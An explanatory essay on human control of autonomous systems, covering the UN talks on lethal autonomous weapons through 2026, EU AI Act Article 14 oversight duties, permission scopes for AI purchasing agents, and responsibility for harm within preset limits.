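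In a 2016 paper for the UN talks, Heather Roff, a researcher on the ethics of war, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 set out the conditions for human control. The technology has to be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the intended outcome, the weapon and the place. Somebody has to be able to judge and intervene in time, and people have to be accountable afterwards. A weapon could meet these conditions without a person approving each shot. However, Article 36 has also argued that a person must make a legal judgement about each attack, so that a commander can't approve a whole campaign as if it were a single attack.

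Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) applies this to weapons that find their own targets. Operators rely on the target profile, the pattern that triggers an attack, to understand what the weapon will do, so the paper proposes rules for these profiles. On this view, a narrow target class helps a commander keep control.

In a 2015 paper, Scharre and Horowitz based their definition of human control on existing military practice. Since the first archers, soldiers have used weapons they couldn't call back after launch, and a definition that excluded such weapons would also exclude much lawful fighting. Scharre and Horowitz proposed three conditions: operators make informed, conscious decisions to use the weapon, they know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful, and good design, testing and training make their control effective. A commander who draws a careful engagement box could meet all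 three.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in 2018 that apply to any autonomous system:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts on which those reasons depend.
- **Tracing.** At least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do and accepts that others may hold them answerable for its effects.

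The commander approves the attack partly because nobody else is near the radar. If a family stops there, that reason no longer holds, but the munition attacks anyway. It therefore fails the tracking condition in a valley where families may stop, although it could pass in an empty desert. It meets the tracing condition in both places if the commander understands the weapon. The purchasing agent can instead fail the tracing condition. It tracks one of the owner's reasons by checking that a job is still open, but an owner who accepted a vendor's settings without reading them may not understand what the agent can do.

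### The UN text of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS tried to turn human control into measures that states could agree on. Its December 2025 text was provisional, and the group had agreed that no part was settled until the whole text was. The text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" so that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law. According to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks, the chair had moved this phrase from the part on existing law to the part specifically on autonomous weapons.

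States "should ensure" human judgement and control through several measures, each of which leaves something open.

| Measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| A person assesses the legal obligations, under a responsible chain of command | Whether anyone must repeat the assessment when the scene changes |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | How large each limit may be |
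| The system can't significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention | What counts as significant, and how much the person has to understand |
| Timely deactivation, automatic self-destruction or disabling, or both | Whether deactivation has to work without a link |
| A defined perimeter | Whether anyone has to watch the perimeter or keep civilians out |

The stated purpose of the limits on scale is to let the people responsible adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects. A box could therefore have all four limits and still not achieve that purpose. For example, a commander who approves a box covering a city for a month has limited the area and duration but can't foresee what the weapon will encounter.

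The word "significantly" is also imprecise. Suppose the munition's software could move every edge of its 12 km by 8 km box outward by 300 metres to allow for navigation errors. The box would grow from 96 km² to about 108 km², or by 13%. It is unclear from the text whether that is significant, so the commander should approve either the larger box or a fixed one.

A preset target class doesn't take a weapon out of the text's scope. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, stated a similar understanding on the day of adoption in September, according to a United Nations transcript. The UN generates these transcripts automatically, and they aren't official records. Much like Directive 3000.09, the group distinguishes a formation that people have picked out from a class within which the weapon chooses, and its definition covers only the second. An engagement box leaves the choice of individual target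 to the weapon, so it can't be justified by another delegation's argument, also in a United Nations transcript, that personnel have already made the critical judgement once they determine a specific target.

### Deciding before launch

During the final week of talks, which began on 31 August, the chair proposed that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly" if they determined, from the attack's anticipated effects, that it would comply with the law. The United Nations transcript shows how far delegations differed on whether a determination before launch is enough.

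Norway said that it can be enough, but not always. It cited Article 57 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians and, as Norway reads it, to reassess when circumstances change. Norway wanted people to remain able to act on such judgements. Pakistan worried that a commander's good-faith determination could substitute for control, whatever the weapon then did.

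Singapore replied that requiring people to be able to act throughout the operation would contradict the idea of autonomy, and gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway answered that it wasn't asking for constant control, only for the ability to apply a judgement whenever the law requires one. Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can stop it, but that an autonomous weapon's software can still abort the attack. This is true of the munition, which ignores doubtful signals, but it can abort only in response to changes its sensors detect.

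Israel wanted to drop the determination. It argued that people can also exercise judgement through design, operating limits and mission planning, and that the law doesn't require a human determination for each use. The ICRC took a position in between. It reads the law of war as requiring people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not always to control the weapon directly. It considers limits on duration and area a mandatory minimum, although their size can vary.

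The United States has its own standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", from Directive 3000.09. In a 2018 paper for the UN group, it said that no single level suits every situation, and that the standard doesn't require manual control but does require people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a US statement to the group, discussed weapons that someone activates without intending to strike any specific target. It left open when a commander may rely on a machine's assessment that something is a military objective.

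According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the US delegation rejected the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Pakistan responded to this line of argument in September by distinguishing care, which is how a person behaves, from capacity, which is the ability to act. A commander could take great care, spending a day studying the valley, and still have no way to stop the munition at minute 50. Pakistan also noted that the United States had accepted that people should put their judgements into effect, including through measures taken before use, so the two positions may be closer than their wording suggests.

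### What the group adopted

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The talks had changed the December text in several ways:

- **The order of the words.** "Control and human judgment" replaced "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Israel thought the old phrase suggested continuous supervision. Pakistan objected that the new order could suggest that a machine may control itself, and Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the word "human" attached to both terms.
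- **Changes by the system.** In the draft of 3 September, the chair used "material" throughout because he found words such as "substantially" ambiguous, a United Nations transcript shows. The new word doesn't settle whether a 13% larger box is acceptable either.
- **Making and selling weapons.** The same draft dropped a paragraph telling states not to manufacture, acquire or transfer weapons that can't be used lawfully. Some states rejected "shall" as treaty language, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations.
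- **Number of engagements.** The chair's proposal earlier that week left out this limit. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked him to restore it, while Denmark welcomed the deletion.

Norway defended the cap on engagements as a practical way to keep a weapon's actions in line with what the commander intended, because someone has to authorise any attacks beyond the cap. The Danish delegate welcomed the cap's removal without giving a reason. China wanted to remove the limits on duration and area as well, and keep only the limit on types of targets. A commander could then send a weapon after a permitted type of target anywhere, for as long as the weapon's fuel lasted.

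The chair described the measures in the 3 September draft as essentially those of the group's 2023 report. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), that report called for limits on the types of targets and on the duration and scope of operations. This suggests that the cap on engagements didn't return, but states were still negotiating the next day. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists the adopted report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Anyone citing it in support of such a cap should check paragraph 36 first.

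States also attached their own interpretations. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. It also said a weapon may act autonomously within mission parameters that a person has authorised, including for navigation and self-protection. If a commander authorised a weapon to protect itself without naming a target class, it could attack whatever threatened it, and the commander would have little idea what it might attack.

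According to a United Nations transcript, Russia said the following week that human control is important for complying with the law, but that each state should choose its forms and methods. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions. That position would leave other states with no agreed measure for judging whether a box is too large. Austria regretted that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

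### The mandate until 2028

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. More than 100 states wanted a new treaty, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on The Guardian and the Associated Press. Russia drew out the talks, and the United States also opposed binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so a few objections were enough to block a treaty mandate.

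Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument instead. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had backed negotiations. The expert group has until 2028 to develop the instrument, and will recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews. Until the group finishes, commanders have to work from existing law, their own national rules and the September elements. Türkiye and others accepted those elements on the understanding that they create no new obligations.

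### Foreseeing what will be inside the box

Even the states that want the strictest wording in the UN text accept that control doesn't require constant supervision. A reasonable test of control is whether the person who approved the limits can foresee what will be inside them until they expire, or can still act if something changes. The munition loses its link at minute 15, so after that the commander has to rely on foresight.

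Suppose scouts watched the radar's site for a week and saw a civilian vehicle stop there about once every ten hours, for 15 minutes each time. If the visits come at random, the chance that someone is there at any given moment is about 0.1 × 0.25, or 2.5%. A last look at minute 15 that finds the site empty lowers this only briefly. The chance is about 1.7% if the munition strikes at minute 25, and it is 2.5% again from minute 30, because any vehicle there must have arrived since the last look. For most of the window, the commander is relying only on the week of watching.

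A commander could accept a 2.5% risk to destroy a radar that threatens many aircraft, and could explain that decision afterwards. But the figure holds only if the next hour resembles the past week. If fighting breaks out in a nearby town, families may drive into the valley to escape it. At 30 km/h, a car can cover 32 km in the 65 minutes between launch and the end of the window, so the commander needs to know about people that far away by road, far outside the box. Ending the window at minute 35 would cut that distance to 17.5 km.

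Singapore's air-defence example can pass the same test if the crew knows who else is in the sky, because the interceptor flies for seconds and almost nothing can change on the way. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did not know who else was in the sky.

The purchasing agent's owner can foresee less, because the agent chooses its own steps, but has longer to intervene. If the agent orders a part at ten and the supplier ships it at four, the owner has six hours to notice that the farmer has sold the tractor and cancel the order. During a two-week holiday without messages, the owner can't intervene, and the agent could spend €4,000 within its weekly cap. The owner's foresight can also decline without warning. If the vendor replaces the agent's language model, every limit stays the same, but the owner's trials with the old model become less useful for predicting how the agent will behave.

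| Situation | Can the person foresee what will happen? | Can the person still act? | In control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munition, quiet valley | Yes, from a week of watching | No, after minute 15 | Yes, by foresight alone |
| Munition, fighting nearby | No | No, after minute 15 | No |
| Agent, owner at work | Partly | Yes, until the supplier ships | Yes |
| Agent, owner away for two weeks | Partly | No | Only for routine, returnable parts |

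In the second case, the commander could keep a link open through a relay aircraft or use a weapon that a person guides. In the last case, the owner could let the agent restock ordinary parts and ask a colleague to handle the rest.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law on civilian AI puts more weight on the ability to act. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

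- understand the system's abilities and limitations, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt safely

The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. This requirement resembles the UN group's idea of context-appropriate control. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

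These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Article 14 covers neither running example. The Act excludes systems used solely for military purposes, and buying tractor parts isn't on its list of high-risk uses. If the workshop used an agent to rank job applicants, the article would apply. A permission scope would hardly satisfy its wording, because a scope restricts what an agent can reach without helping anyone understand or override its choices. A munition out of contact couldn't meet the article's requirement for a stop procedure that a person can use.

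The article has a weakness that the ICRC noticed in the UN measures, some of which require only that a person can do something, not that the person does it. An agent that ranks applicants overnight can have a working stop button while everyone who could press it is asleep. The overseers can still reject the ranking in the morning, but they can't recall rejection letters the agent has already sent. Some control therefore has to come from limits set beforehand, such as a ban on sending letters.

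### Accepting a permission scope

Someone who connects an agent to an email account usually sees a list of what the agent will be able to do and a button marked "Allow". Clicking it grants the agent that authority but may involve very little judgement. Users of one coding agent accepted more than nine in ten permission requests, though we can't tell from that figure alone whether they understood the requests.

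A 2012 study by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, found that 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when they installed an Android app. In an online survey, only 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what certain permissions allowed. Phone permissions have changed since then, but agents are harder to predict than apps, so there is little reason to expect people to do better with agent permissions.

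When a permission screen offers everything or nothing, the user decides only whether they want the service, and the developer who wrote the list of permissions decides the scope. The user is in much the same position as the operator Article 36 describes, who presses a button when a computer prompts them.

A user has judged the scope if they can name the worst thing it allows, know when it ends, and had a narrower option to choose. The workshop owner who set a weekly cap of €2,000 after working out that the busiest week needs €1,700 has judged it. If another owner accepted a vendor's default of €2,000 without considering it, an auditor could tell the two apart only if the first owner had recorded a reason. A setup screen can prompt some judgement by leaving the amount and payees blank.

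Commanders can approve a box in the same way. If planning software proposes the edges and time window and an officer signs after 20 seconds, the box has a named human approver who judged almost nothing. The December text tells states to reduce this tendency, called automation bias, as much as possible. Before the officer signs, staff could ask them to write down who might enter the area while the window is open, since an officer who can't answer isn't ready to sign.

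### Who answers for harm within the limits

Panama argued in Geneva that human control matters partly because investigators need to establish who is legally responsible when an autonomous weapon breaks the law. The December text holds states and individuals responsible for their decisions about these weapons, rules out blaming the machine, and requires states to have a way to investigate incidents.

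The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a highly autonomous weapon does. The programmer can't foresee what it will choose, the commander doesn't control its choices, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. His argument is strongest against weapons that learn or plan for themselves. If a munition follows a fixed pattern in a known place, its commander can foresee the range of outcomes and be held responsible for accepting them.

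Answering for an outcome can mean explaining it, paying for it or being punished for it, and one often applies without the others. Suppose the family dies beside the radar after a quiet week. The commander can explain the 2.5% and the reasons for accepting it. But a war crimes prosecutor would generally have to prove intent or knowledge, so the commander probably committed no crime. The Ukrainian delegation pointed to the "reasonable military commander" standard, developed by the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, under which an attack is judged by what such a commander would have concluded from the information available. If the attack was lawful, the state may owe the family nothing, although armed forces sometimes make payments without admitting fault.

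If the limits were set carelessly, responsibility shifts to whoever set them. In the Tornado case, the inquiry found fault with target criteria that the Patriot crew hadn't written. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the tendency to blame the nearest person for a failure they could barely influence. Investigators can avoid this by asking who chose each limit, who could have narrowed it and who knew the situation had changed.

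The business that uses the purchasing agent is legally responsible for its purchases by default. In most of the United States, software agents can form a binding contract even if nobody reviewed what they did. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about a refund. If the workshop's agent buys a €390 gearbox for a scrapped tractor, the workshop's owner will probably have to pay the supplier or rely on its returns policy.

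Recovering the money from the company that built the agent is harder, because the gearbox order broke no limit and software contracts often cap what the vendor owes. A revised EU directive extends product liability to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates people for injuries and certain private losses, so it wouldn't cover a business's wasted order. An owner who wants the vendor to share such losses has to get that into the contract before the agent starts work.
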